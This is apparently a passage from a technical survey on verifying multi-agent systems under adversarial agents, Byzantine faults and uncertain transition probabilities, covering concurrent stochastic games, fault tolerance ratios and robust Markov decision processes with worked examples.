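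Suppose that the players in the matching game play again whenever their numbers differ, and player 1 wants a match within k rounds. The value is 0 with no rounds left and 0.5 with one round left. With two rounds left, a match is worth 1 and a mismatch is worth 0.5, so the value is 0.75. With three rounds left, it is 0.875. The values approach 1 as k grows, and player 1 can eventually achieve a match with probability 1 by tossing a fair coin in every round. In ATL, by contrast, player 1 cannot enforce a match even with unlimited time, because the antagonist can always pick the other number.

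Kwiatkowska and colleagues built this method into PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for games. It works on exact models, in which every transition probability is a single known number. In each round of the calculation, it solves one linear programme per state, which also gives the probabilities with which the coalition should pick its actions. Solving these programmes is the most computationally demanding part of the analysis. In their tests, the largest model, with about 3 million states, took a little over an hour, while models with 10,000 states took a few seconds.

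One case study is a futures market that can bar investors from trading. With a single investor, it made no difference whether the investor and the market chose in turn or at the same time. The market has the same information as the investor and can work out when investing is best, so it does not need to see the investor's decision.

With two competing investors, the timing does matter. Both decide each month whether to invest, and both earn less if they cash in their shares in the same month. Kwiatkowska and colleagues computed the highest expected profit that investor 1 can guarantee over three months if investor 2 and the market both work against it. In the turn-based model, the best strategy is to invest in the first month, when the market cannot bar anyone, for an expected profit of 3.75. In the concurrent model, investor 1 can guarantee about 4.33 with the following strategy:

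| Month | Situation | Probability of investing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 0.495 |
| 2 | Investor 2 has cashed in | 1 |
| 2 | Investor 2 has not cashed in, shares rose | 0.965 |
| 2 | Investor 2 has not cashed in, shares fell | 0.954 |
| 3 | Any | 1 |

The gain of about 15% comes from secrecy. Investor 2 can no longer be sure of investing in the same month as investor 1.

Turn-based models can also be too optimistic. In another case study, three service providers share information about how much they trust a user, who may or may not pay. In the turn-based model, the user has to finish dealing with one provider before approaching the next, but in the concurrent model the user can request services from several at once and leave without paying before they can warn one another. The user obtains more unpaid services this way than in the turn-based model.

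### Opponents who must eventually act

The antagonist in the railway example wins by refusing the train forever. An engineer who considers this impossible can restrict the antagonist with a fairness constraint, a rule about which moves an agent must make infinitely often. Alur and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Under weak fairness, the controller must eventually grant a request that stays open without interruption. Under strong fairness, a controller that faces requests infinitely often must grant them infinitely often.

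The train can ensure that it enters the crossing only under strong fairness, by asking again after every refusal. Under weak fairness, the controller can deny every request. Each denial ends the request and sends the train back to its starting point, so no request ever stays open, even if the train keeps asking. Neither constraint sets a deadline, so even under strong fairness the controller may refuse any finite number of times before it lets the train enter.

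Alur and colleagues apply similar constraints to a protocol for sending messages over an unreliable channel. They assume that the environment cannot return wrong acknowledgements forever, which rules out permanent failure without assigning a probability to failure.

### At most f faulty agents

In a large system, it's often more plausible that a few agents will misbehave than that all of them will. Let N be the set of all n agents, and suppose that at most f of them are faulty. In distributed computing, a fault is Byzantine if the faulty agent may do anything, including lying, staying silent and conspiring with other faulty agents. The remaining agents are honest, meaning that they follow their instructions. A guarantee against Byzantine faults has the form

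∃σ ∀B ⊆ N with |B| ≤ f ∀τ : Prob(φ | agents outside B follow σ, agents in B follow τ) ≥ p.

The joint strategy σ contains instructions for every agent. The adversary then picks the set B of faulty agents and replaces their instructions with τ.

The limit f on the number of faulty agents often determines whether a simple method works. Suppose n sensors observe the same yes-or-no fact, at most f of them are faulty, and the honest ones report it correctly. A majority vote gives the right answer no matter which sensors are faulty if n is greater than 2f. If n equals 2f, the faulty sensors can force a tie.

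A faulty agent makes it harder for the others to agree on a value by exchanging messages, because it can tell different agents different things. Suppose that the first of three agents sends an order to the other two. The second agent receives "attack", but the third reports having received "retreat". The second agent cannot tell whether the first sent conflicting orders or the third is lying about the order it received. It is a classic theorem that agreement without signed messages requires n > 3f, where n is the number of agents and f is the number that may be faulty.

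The coalition operator does not express this kind of guarantee directly. An engineer could check ⟨⟨N \ B⟩⟩P≥p[φ] for each possible set B of faulty agents, which takes 120 checks if there are ten agents and three may be faulty. But the honest agents can use a different strategy in each check, so even if all 120 succeed, this shows only that the honest agents can reach their goal if they know who is faulty.

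### Knowing who is faulty

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and only one leads to the goal. Two informants know which door is right. One always tells the truth and the other always lies.

An agent that knows which informant is honest follows that informant's advice and succeeds with probability 1. The agent can therefore guarantee success in a coalition with either informant 1 or informant 2.

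An agent that does not know which informant is honest can guarantee only a 0.5 probability of success. Suppose that informant 1 recommends the left door and informant 2 the right. This could be because informant 1 is honest and the left door is correct, or because informant 2 is honest and the right door is correct. The agent has the same information in both cases, so it must go left with the same probability x. It succeeds with probability x in the first case and 1 − x in the second, so the guarantee is the smaller of the two, which is highest at x = 0.5. A third informant would solve the problem if at most one of the three lies, since the agent could follow the majority.

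Not knowing which informant lies may matter less over time. Suppose the task repeats many times with the same two informants, and the agent learns after each attempt whether it chose the right door. After the first attempt, it knows who lies and never fails again. If the liar sometimes tells the truth, the agent still fails at most once, because the informants are right whenever they agree, and the agent learns who lies from the outcome the first time they disagree.

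This reasoning requires the same informant to be the liar throughout. If the adversary can pick a new liar before each attempt, the agent learns nothing from past attempts, and the probability that it succeeds k times in a row can be as low as 0.5ᵏ. An engineer who limits the number of faulty agents should therefore also state whether the faults can move between agents, as a virus or an intruder can.

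### Injecting faults into a model

Real faults, such as a jammed valve or a robot that fails to turn, are often much more limited than Byzantine faults, which can include elaborate deception. In *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, Ezekiel and Lomuscio automate the analysis of such limited faults. Their method takes a model in which all agents behave correctly and automatically adds chosen faults, while keeping the agents' original behaviour possible. A model checker then checks whether the system still meets its requirements and whether it recovers.

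The fault is still adversarial in its timing. The model contains no failure rates, so a requirement that holds on all runs must hold no matter when the fault occurs. The adversary chooses that time, but the possible faults are limited to a fixed list.

The requirements can also refer to what agents know. In these logics, an agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. In this sense, the agent with two informants does not know who is lying. In *A methodology for automatic diagnosability analysis*, Ezekiel and Lomuscio use fault injection to determine which faults a system's agents can diagnose. Designers can use their program's report early, while it's still cheap to add a sensor or a third informant.

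### Fault tolerance for systems of any size

Designers do not always know how many agents a system will have, especially in robot swarms, whose members may fail or join during operation. A limit on the share of faulty agents is then more useful than a limit on their number. *Verifying Fault-tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* gives a method for checking a limit that the engineer specifies. In the later *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano compute the limit itself. They define a system as λ-tolerant if the requirement holds for every total number of agents as long as the faulty share is at most λ, and they look for the lowest λ at which this fails.

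For a fixed number of agents, the algorithm starts from the states that violate the requirement and works backwards. It labels each state with the smallest share of faulty agents that can cause a violation from there. The label of the initial state is the answer for a system of that size.

To cover all sizes, the method needs a cutoff, a number c such that any requirement of the relevant kind that holds with c agents also holds with more. The algorithm computes the ratio for every size from 1 to c, or up to a larger number d if the user wants more precision, and returns the lowest ratio. No algorithm can solve this problem for all systems, so the method returns no answer if it does not find a cutoff.

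Kouvaros and colleagues tested three systems. In the first, trains share a tunnel, and a train in the tunnel should know that no other train is there. In the second, robots carry an object together, and all non-faulty robots should always move towards the target. In the third, robots in a swarm try to stay close together, and every non-faulty robot should know that it will repeatedly have enough neighbours.

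| System | Fault | Cutoff | Ratio found | Range for the exact threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains in a tunnel | Train gets stuck | 3 | 33% | 0–33% |
| Robots carrying an object | Robot moves the wrong way | 2 | 50% | 0–50% |
| Swarm staying together | Robot fails to turn | 4 | 33% | 8–33% |

The last column follows from their theorem that the exact threshold is at most 1/d below the ratio found. In the experiments, d was equal to the cutoff, so the ranges are wide. A ratio of 33% for the trains means that one faulty train in three can break the requirement, but it does not establish that a system of a hundred trains would tolerate even one faulty train. With d = 100, the range would shrink to one percentage point, but the algorithm would have to analyse systems of up to 100 agents, and it took 986 seconds on the swarm with no more than four.

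The results also apply only to the kinds of fault included in the model. A robot that fails to turn hinders its neighbours, but robots that broadcast false positions might break up the swarm even if they made up a much smaller share of it.

### Blocked moves and limited budgets

Some agents can't act in place of others but can prevent them from acting, for example by closing a road, jamming a radio channel or disabling a network connection. *Coalition Obstruction Temporal Logic* (Catta, Leneutre and colleagues, 2025) models such situations as a graph in which one side moves from state to state and an opposing coalition temporarily disables some of the available moves. Each way of blocking has a cost. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ⁿφ means that coalition C has a blocking strategy that costs at most n at each step and leaves only paths on which φ is true.

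In the case study, the blockers are defenders. An attacker wants to reach a server in company 2's network. They can break into the office network of either company 1 or company 2, steal credentials there for an industrial control system that connects the two companies, and reach the server from the control system. Each of the three networks has its own security team. The attacker's first and last moves are too expensive to block, but each office team can block the theft of credentials from its own network.

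Even together, the teams for company 1's office network and the control system cannot protect the server, because the attacker can go through company 2. The two office teams can protect it without the control system's team. When such a check fails, the companies can see which team the coalition is missing.

The logic applies equally to hostile blockers. An engineer can check whether blockers with a limit of n have a strategy that keeps a robot from ever reaching its destination. If they do not, every blocking strategy within that limit leaves the robot some route there. Checking a formula takes polynomial time when the blockers see the full state.

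Catta and colleagues argue that ATL does not suit such problems because it assumes a fixed game graph. But one could describe the same contest in ATL by letting the blockers choose first at each step and the other side choose among the remaining moves. The new logic's main advantage is that the limit n is part of the formula, so an engineer can vary n without building a new model.

The limit n applies to each step separately, so the blockers never exhaust their budget. *ATL∗AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli, 2026) considers a budget that does run out. In its model, an attacker tries to take over five servers, and two defenders share a fixed budget for monitoring and repairing them. The required order of steps limits the attacker, who must scan a server before exploiting it and gain ordinary access before administrator rights.

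Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcaide and Belardinelli's model checker finds the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee that no server remains compromised after ten steps. This budget depends on the rule for which repairs the available evidence permits. It is 10 if defenders may respond only in proportion to the warning signs, and 12 if they may respond at full strength to any critical sign. It is 14 under a rule that gives more weight to more dangerous signs, and also under one that counts the kinds of sign. The rules were added because ATL\* assumes that agents see everything, and defenders would otherwise respond to intrusions they could not have noticed.

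### Is total hostility realistic?

Other agents usually have their own interests, which rarely include harming the coalition. Parker notes that agents in many applications do not have directly opposing goals. Few companies, for example, would discharge their waste every day regardless of the cost to themselves. Real agents also find it hard to coordinate in secret, and they may not know the coalition's strategy. An engineer who assumes total hostility may therefore reject a system that would work well, or pay for protection against coordinated attacks that will never happen.

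One argument for treating other agents as adversaries is that engineers don't have to predict what those agents want or how competently they will pursue it. Weaker assumptions rely on such a prediction, which may be right today and wrong after a software update, a change of ownership or a break-in. A guarantee against every strategy covers all of these cases.

Alur and colleagues point out that such a guarantee also carries over to larger systems, since a component that can enforce a goal on its own can still do so in any system that contains it. A goal that is merely possible when the component's environment cooperates may become impossible once the component is combined with others.

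This defence works only when verification succeeds. When it fails, the engineer learns that some joint behaviour of the other agents would defeat the coalition, but not that they would behave that way. In the railway example, failure does not show that the train will never get through. The failure is still useful, because the tool can often produce the opponents' best strategy. If this strategy requires perfect coordination between rivals, or a controller that refuses every request forever, the engineer can exclude it with one of the restrictions above or model the agents' actual interests.

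Each restriction is an assumption that needs its own evidence. Suppose a system of ten agents tolerates three faults. If each agent fails independently with probability 0.05, the probability of more than three failures is about 0.1%. But if all ten run the same software, a single bug or successful attack can affect all of them at once, and the limit of three offers no protection. Such a limit is easier to justify if the agents come from different manufacturers or run on separate networks.

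Modellers can also restrict the adversary without meaning to. Unlike a real user, the user in the turn-based model of the service providers could deal with only one provider at a time, and this restriction hid part of the loss.

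## Sets of possible models

As well as limiting the hostile agents, an engineer must decide how far the transition probabilities can depart from the nominal model. The uncertainty set U contains the probabilities the engineer allows, and its shape determines whether a computer can work out a guarantee in a reasonable time.

### Ways to describe an error

In the formulas below, P is the nominal transition function, P′ is any member of the set, and a is an action or, in a game, a joint action.

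The simplest set puts the same bound ε on every probability:

|P′(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)| ≤ ε for all s, a and s′.

The river with errors of up to 0.05 has this form, which suits a general allowance for error when the engineer has no reason to trust some estimates more than others. The probabilities for each state and action must still sum to 1, so nature can lower one only by raising others.

Interval models give each transition its own lower and upper bound, so a transition observed ten thousand times can have a narrow interval and a rare one a wide interval. He and Parker use intervals for their games because intervals fit errors that have a known size but no known pattern, and because the resulting sets are convex. In a convex set, every mixture of two members is also a member, which makes the worst member much easier to find.

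An L1 ball limits the total error in a distribution instead of the error in each entry:

Σ |P′(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)| ≤ d(s, a), summed over all next states s′.

The difference between bounding each probability and using an L1 ball matters when there are many possible next states. Suppose ten states are equally likely to come next. A bound of ε = 0.05 on each probability lets nature take 0.05 from each of five states and add 0.05 to each of the other five, which moves a quarter of the total probability. An L1 ball with d = 0.1 lets nature move only 0.05 in total. The L1 ball suits an engineer who knows roughly how wrong a whole distribution may be, but not where the error lies.

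Other sets measure error in proportion to the nominal probability. Wiesemann, in *Robust and Data-Driven Markov Decision Processes*, gives formulas for several, including a ball based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

Σ P′(s, a, s′) log(P′(s, a, s′) / P(s, a, s′)) ≤ κ.

With κ = 0.005, a nominal probability of 0.5 can range from about 0.45 to 0.55. A nominal probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.021, whereas a bound of ε = 0.05 would let it rise to 0.06. KL balls therefore suit sampling errors, which tend to be smaller in absolute terms for rare events. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, argue that early models defined by linear constraints represent statistical uncertainty badly and so produce overcautious strategies. Their review also covers sets that constrain moments of the unknown distribution, such as its mean, instead of its distance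 from a nominal one.

Unlike these measures, the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance takes account of how similar two states are. Moving an amount of probability m from state i to state j contributes m times the distance between i and j, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. In the river example, let neighbouring quality levels be 1 apart, so that high and low are 2 apart. If the nominal model predicts high water with certainty, a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 allows normal water with probability up to 0.05, but low water with probability only up to 0.025. Such a ball suits errors that displace the outcome slightly, as when a robot stops one square short of its predicted position.

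Sometimes the engineer has a few rival hypotheses instead of a margin of error. A multi-environment MDP represents these as a finite list of transition functions P₁, …, Pₙ over the same states and actions, and one of the functions is the true one. Suilen and colleagues mention robots that may be in any of several possible worlds. The set isn't convex, because it doesn't include mixtures of the listed functions.

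Finally, several probabilities may depend on the same unknown quantity. In a parametric model, each transition probability is a function of shared parameters, usually a polynomial or a ratio of two polynomials. Berthon and colleagues give a version of the river with one parameter x between 0 and 0.25. When only one company treats its wastewater, normal water quality becomes high with probability 0.5 + x, and high quality stays high with probability 0.75 − x. A larger x therefore makes the water quality both recover and deteriorate faster. This form suits errors with a common cause, such as temperature or the age of a component.

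### Transitions that appear or vanish

A set of models is graph-preserving if all its members assign nonzero probability to the same transitions. The parametric river meets this condition because no probability that varies with x reaches 0 for x between 0 and 0.25. If x could reach 0.5, the transition from normal to low would have probability 0 at that value.

Algorithms for properties without a time limit often rely on graph preservation, which means that every model in the set has the same possible transitions. Before computing any probabilities, they use the graph of these transitions to find the states from which the target is certain or impossible to reach. If the graph varies between models, this analysis may be right for some and wrong for others.

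The guaranteed probability can also jump when a transition vanishes. Suppose company 1 always treats, company 2 always discharges, and low water returns to normal with a probability between ℓ and 0.25, while all other probabilities are nominal. The water eventually becomes high with probability 1 for any positive ℓ, but if ℓ is 0, nature can keep low water low for ever, so the guarantee from low water drops to 0. Computing the guarantee for smaller and smaller positive values of ℓ does not reveal this jump, because the result is always 1. Properties with a time limit have no such jump, because their probabilities change continuously with ℓ.

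In He and Parker's interval games, a lower bound may be 0 only if the upper bound is also 0, so all models in the set have the same possible transitions. The ε-perturbed river does not follow this rule. In the nominal model, high water is certain to become normal if both companies discharge, but Berthon and colleagues point out that with ε = 0.05 it may instead fall straight to low with a small probability. They do not need to exclude such cases because the algorithms they build on work even when a transition's probability drops to 0.

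This difference can decide whether a system is safe. Suppose the river starts high and both companies always treat, so that in the nominal model the water stays high forever. If the engineer keeps impossible transitions impossible, the probability of never seeing low water remains 1 however the other probabilities change. If each probability may be wrong by up to 0.05, nature can send the river to low water with probability 0.05 at every step. The probability of avoiding low water for n steps is then 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.60 for ten steps and 0.006 for a hundred. The companies have no better strategy, because nature can make the probability of low water at the next step at least 0.05 in every state and for every joint action.

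Some forms of uncertainty set allow changes to the graph in only one direction:

| Form of set | Can nature add a missing transition? | Can nature remove an existing one? |
|---|---|---|
| Bound of ε on every probability | Yes | Yes, if its probability is at most ε |
| L1 ball of radius d | Yes | Yes, if its probability is at most d/2 |
| KL ball | No | Yes, if the ball is large enough |
| KL ball with P and P′ swapped | Yes | No |
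| Wasserstein ball | Yes | Yes, if the ball is large enough |

The KL divergence of a perturbed model P′ from the nominal model P divides by the nominal probabilities, so it is infinite if P′ adds a transition that has probability zero in P. If P and P′ are swapped in the formula, the divergence is infinite when P′ removes a transition that P allows.

Graph preservation is a strong assumption about an attacker, who may open a route that the designers thought impossible or close one they relied on. If the engineer anticipates a route that only does harm, they can give the dangerous transition an interval such as 0.000001 to 0.05, which satisfies He and Parker's rule. The worst case is at the upper end anyway, so the guarantee for ten steps is still 0.60. This remedy fails for helpful transitions that an attacker can block completely. With a tiny positive lower bound on the return from low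 to normal water, the guaranteed probability of eventually reaching high water would be 1, when the correct figure is 0.

### From samples to a set

The size of a set can come from data. Suppose a monitor records n occasions on which the water was normal and only company 1 treated. Let p be the true probability of high water at the next step and p̂ the share of occasions on which it followed. Hoeffding's inequality, which also underlies the earlier bound on simulation runs, states that

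Prob(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For ε = 0.05, the right-hand side falls to 0.01 when n = ln(200)/0.005, or about 1,060. With that many samples, the interval from p̂ − 0.05 to p̂ + 0.05 contains p with 99% confidence.

This confidence applies to one interval. The river has 3 states, 4 joint actions and 3 possible next states, so it has 36 transition probabilities. If each interval has a 0.01 chance of missing the true probability, the chance that at least one misses could be as high as 0.36. To keep that chance below 0.01, the engineer can allow each interval a failure probability of 0.01/36, which raises the requirement to 1,777 samples for each state and joint action, or 21,324 in total. All 36 intervals then hold at once with 99% confidence. When they do, any strategy the engineer computes from them performs at least as well on the true river as its guarantee, even though the engineer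 chose it after seeing the data.

The 99% refers to the method of collecting data and computing intervals, which would produce a set of models that excludes the true river for at most 1% of data sets. As in the drone tests, it is separate from the probability in the guarantee. A guarantee of 0.45 is valid unless the data set is one of those exceptions, in which case the true figure could be anything.

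Like the bounds for sampled weather, the calculation requires independent samples from the system that will be used, so it guarantees nothing if a new factory opens upstream after the monitoring ends, or if the water level depends on rainfall that the model omits. An opponent can also exploit gaps in the data. If company 2 always treats during monitoring, the data will contain no samples of what happens when it discharges, and those probabilities could lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If "discharge" covers both small and large spills, company 2 can make small ones during monitoring and large ones later. The recorded frequencies would then depend on company 2's choice of spill size, which the model should include among the opponent's actions.

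Samples also cannot show that a transition is impossible. If low water never follows in 1,060 samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval from 0 to 0.05, which violates graph preservation. A transition with probability 0.001 has about a 35% chance of not appearing in that many samples. Engineers who set a transition's probability to exactly 0 therefore need some other reason, such as a physical law.

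Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) build a single confidence region from a recorded history of states and actions, and then compute the strategy with the best worst-case performance over it. Wiesemann's slides describe the region as the overlap of two sets. One contains every transition function that the engineer considers structurally possible. The other contains those that make the recorded history nearly as likely as the best-fitting function does:

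log L(P′) ≥ log L(P*) − δ,

where L is the likelihood of the history, P* the function that maximises it, and δ a margin based on the chi-squared distribution.

For a single probability and 1,060 samples at 99% confidence, δ is about 3.32. An observed frequency of 0.5 then gives an interval from 0.46 to 0.54, slightly narrower than Hoeffding's. The difference is much larger for rare events. An observed frequency of 0.02 gives an interval from about 0.011 to 0.033, whereas Hoeffding's runs from 0 to 0.07. With the likelihood set, nature cannot give probability zero to a transition that has occurred, since the history would then have been impossible. However, the set's confidence level is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality holds for any number. The likelihood set also requires a history that keeps returning to every state and action.

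### Rectangularity

Sets of transition functions also differ in whether nature's choice for one state or action restricts its choices for others. A set U is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a product of sets U(s, a), each containing distributions for one state-action pair, so nature can choose a distribution for each pair independently. A set is s-rectangular if it is a product of sets U(s), one for each state. The probabilities for different actions in the same state may then depend on one another, but those in different states may not. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

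The ε-perturbed river is (s,a)-rectangular. In the nominal river, when only one company treats, it makes no difference which one. An engineer who is sure of this symmetry can require the next-state distributions for the two actions to stay equal under perturbation. The set is then s-rectangular but no longer (s,a)-rectangular, because nature's choice for "only company 1 treats" fixes its choice for "only company 2 treats" in the same state. Under this kind of dependence, it matters whether nature sees the agents' actions before choosing.

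The parametric river is not rectangular in either sense, because x links the probabilities in normal water to those in high water. Lists of environments are usually not rectangular either. The "lightning does not strike twice" model is also non-rectangular. It allows at most a fixed number of states to depart from their nominal probabilities, much as a limit f restricts the number of faulty agents.

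### The cost of ignoring dependence

Many tools assume rectangularity, so an engineer may have to replace a non-rectangular set with a larger rectangular one. The parametric river shows what this can cost. Suppose the water is normal now, company 1 always treats, and the goal is high water two steps later. Company 2 does most harm by discharging at both steps. If the water falls to low at the first step, it cannot be high at the second, so the only successful path goes from normal to high and then stays high. Its probability is

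(0.5 + x)(0.75 − x) = 0.375 + 0.25x − x².

This equals 0.375 at x = 0 and x = 0.25 and is higher in between, peaking at about 0.391 at x = 0.125. Company 1 can therefore guarantee 0.375, the figure that Berthon and colleagues give.

Now suppose the engineer records only that each of the two probabilities lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Nature can choose 0.5 for both, and the guarantee falls to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This choice corresponds to x = 0 in normal water and x = 0.25 in high water, a combination that no member of the original set contains.

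The lower figure is still a valid guarantee for the parametric river, because the rectangular set includes every model in the original set. But it is too cautious, and a regulator who relied on it to enforce a minimum probability of 0.3 would reject a company that meets the requirement. The relative gap widens with repetition. If the companies face this two-step task three times, starting from normal water each time, the probability of three successes is at least 0.375³, or about 0.053, with the shared parameter, and at least 0.25³, or about 0.016, with independent probabilities.

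Dependence does not always affect the guarantee. If a larger x lowered both probabilities, nature would choose x = 0.25 in both states, and the rectangular set would give the same guarantee as the original set. The same is true of the coin of unknown bias when the goal is two successes, but not when the goal is a success followed by a failure.

### When working backwards is valid

The backward calculation from the first section is called dynamic programming. When the model is uncertain, it also picks the most harmful distribution at each state. These local choices give the right answer if a single member of the set contains all of them. A rectangular set always has such a member because nature can combine distributions freely, but the set for the parametric river does not.

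Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proved a version of this observation for MDPs with discounted rewards, where a reward counts for less the later it arrives. They call a set compatible with dynamic programming if solving one equation per state gives the worst-case value of every memoryless strategy, whatever the rewards. This requires one member of the set to solve the minimisation problems of all the states at once. They showed that only s-rectangular sets, which include the (s,a)-rectangular ones, are compatible in general.

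More sets qualify if the reward depends only on the current state and action. One example is r-rectangular sets, in which every transition distribution is a known mixture of r unknown distributions, called factors, that nature chooses independently. The factors might represent different kinds of weather that affect many routes at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that the smallest rectangular set containing an r-rectangular set gives the same worst-case values. With such rewards, an engineer therefore can't avoid excessive caution by using the factor model instead of that rectangular set.

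Without the condition, computing a strategy's worst case is NP-hard even with a single factor (r = 1), as Grand-Clément shows in notes dated November 2026. The difficulty already appears when the next state always comes from the same unknown distribution w. A reward r(s, s′) for moving from s to s′ then has the long-run average Σ w(s) w(s′) r(s, s′), so nature must minimise a sum of products of unknowns, which is hard in general. If the reward depends only on s, the average is a simple weighted sum.

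### Tractable and intractable cases

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. The following table gives Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem's results, as Suilen and colleagues present them, for discounted rewards when nature fixes its probabilities once. The last column is about computing the worst case for a given strategy.

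| Shape of set | Rectangularity | Strategies that suffice for the best guarantee | Computing the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | (s,a) | Memoryless, deterministic | Polynomial |
| Convex | s | Memoryless, randomised | Polynomial |
| Convex | None | With memory, randomised | NP-hard |
| Not convex | (s,a) | Memoryless, deterministic | NP-hard |
| Not convex | s | With memory, randomised | NP-hard |
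| Not convex | None | With memory, randomised | NP-hard |

"NP-hard" describes the most difficult sets in each row, but some nonconvex sets are easy. For example, if the engineer supplies a short list of distributions for each state and action, an algorithm can find nature's choice by checking every distribution on the list.

Memory helps in non-rectangular models because an agent that remembers what happened in one state can use it to learn about the probabilities in others. In an (s,a)-rectangular model, nature's choice for one state-action pair carries no information about its choices for other pairs.

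A logical puzzle shows why dependence makes the worst case hard to compute. Suppose we want to know whether some assignment of true and false to A, B and C satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B" and "not A or C". We can build a Markov chain that picks one condition at random and then goes through its terms in order. At the term A, it moves to a losing state with probability x, and at "not A" with probability 1 − x. B and C have their own parameters. If the chain gets past every term in the condition, it moves to a winning state. Nature can reduce the probability of winning to 0 exactly when some assignment satisfies all the conditions, so finding the worst case solves the puzzle. Such puzzles are NP-hard when conditions have three or more terms.

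If nature could choose x separately at each place where A appears, it could satisfy each condition on its own and the problem would be trivial. Ou and Bi use a translation of the same puzzle to prove that non-rectangular problems are NP-hard, and they note that rectangularity removes the difficulty by allowing these separate choices.

Finding the best strategy can be hard even when finding the worst case for a given strategy is easy. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a class of problems in which evaluating a strategy takes polynomial time, but finding the best memoryless strategy is NP-hard. The robust objective in these problems has local optima that are not global, so methods that improve a strategy in small steps can get stuck. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that this cannot happen when the set of possible models is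 compatible with dynamic programming.

Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studies convex sets described by linear inequalities. This format is the usual one in practice and can be far more compact than a list of the set's corners. For (s,a)-rectangular sets of this type, a computer can evaluate a deterministic memoryless strategy exactly in polynomial time, so deciding whether some strategy guarantees at least a given value is in NP. For s-rectangular sets, where the best strategy may need to randomise, Pérez shows only that an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the model suffices.

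Pérez also proves that a polynomial-time algorithm for this question would give one for parity games, a class of two-player graph games whose complexity has been open for decades. The difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer when the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose weight, is part of the input. If the discount factor is fixed, repeatedly evaluating and improving a strategy finds the best one in polynomial time.

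Rectangular transition probabilities help less when the goal changes. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that even with (s,a)-rectangular transition probabilities, finding a nearly optimal strategy is NP-hard if the costs are also uncertain and are coupled across states. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) considers regret, which is how much worse a strategy performs than the best strategy for the true model. Minimising the worst-case regret is NP-hard under (s,a)-rectangularity, even if every uncertain transition is a choice between two deterministic outcomes. Regret compares two strategies in the same model, so nature's choices in different states affect the result jointly even when the set allows them to be made independently.

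### Keeping the dependence

Shared parameters can be handled exactly, but the difficulty depends mainly on how many there are. Berthon and colleagues consider whether a target is reached with at least a given probability whatever the agents do. With a bound of ε on each probability, a computer can decide this in polynomial time. With a fixed number of shared parameters, the problem and its negation are both in NP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a computer can check quickly. With an arbitrary number, the problem becomes deciding whether polynomial inequalities hold for all real values of their variables, and the known algorithms for that are much slower.

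For full coalition properties, with partial observation and deterministic strategies of limited memory, Berthon and colleagues obtain the same upper bound on complexity for ε-errors as for a fixed number of parameters. By this measure, coalitions are no harder to verify when errors have a few shared causes than when they are independent. Berthon and colleagues have not proved matching lower bounds, so the complexity of either problem may be lower.

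An engineer can also recover part of the lost precision with a rectangular tool by dividing the range of x into pieces, ignoring the dependence within each piece, and taking the lowest result. In the parametric river, the two probabilities are at least 0.5 and 0.625 when x is between 0 and 0.125, and at least 0.625 and 0.5 when x is between 0.125 and 0.25. Both pieces give a guarantee of 0.3125, which meets the regulator's requirement of 0.3. Four pieces give about 0.344, and further division brings the guarantee as close to 0.375 as the engineer likes. With ten parameters, however, dividing each range into four produces more than a million combinations.

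## What nature and the agents know when they choose

An uncertainty set determines which transition probabilities nature may pick, but not when nature picks them or what it has observed by then. The same set can therefore give different robust values.

### Seeing the agent's last action

Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with a single decision between actions a and b. In a version that reproduces their numbers, the system then moves to a final state worth either 50 or 100. Action a leads to the state worth 50 with probability x, and action b leads to the state worth 100 with the same probability. Nature picks x between 0.1 and 0.9. The expected reward is 100 − 50x for a and 50 + 50x for b.

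If nature sees the action before choosing x, it sets x = 0.9 against a and x = 0.1 against b, and the agent gets 55 either way. If nature must choose x without seeing the action, no single value holds both actions to 55. Its best choice is x = 0.5, which gives the agent 75 whichever action it takes.

The agent has to randomise to secure the 75. Nature knows the agent's strategy even when it does not see the action, so if the agent always plays a, nature chooses x = 0.9 and the agent gets 55. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose its action, it gets 0.5(100 − 50x) + 0.5(50 + 50x) = 75 for every x. Agents may therefore need randomised strategies when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, meaning that nature's choices are independent between states but not between actions. The standard results for such sets assume that nature does not see the last action, and Suilen and colleagues note that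 authors often leave this assumption implicit.

The gap between 55 and 75 arises because the same x applies to both actions. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, nature could fix 0.9 for action a and 0.1 for action b in advance, and the value would be 55 whether or not nature saw the action. Letting nature see the action therefore has the same effect as replacing an s-rectangular set with the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it.

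Dependence between the model errors for different actions does not always change the robust value. Suppose the errors in the river model must be the same no matter which company alone treats its wastewater. Nature's goal is to lower the chance of high water in both cases, so it can choose the same error for both, and company 1's robust value for high water at the next step is still 0.45.

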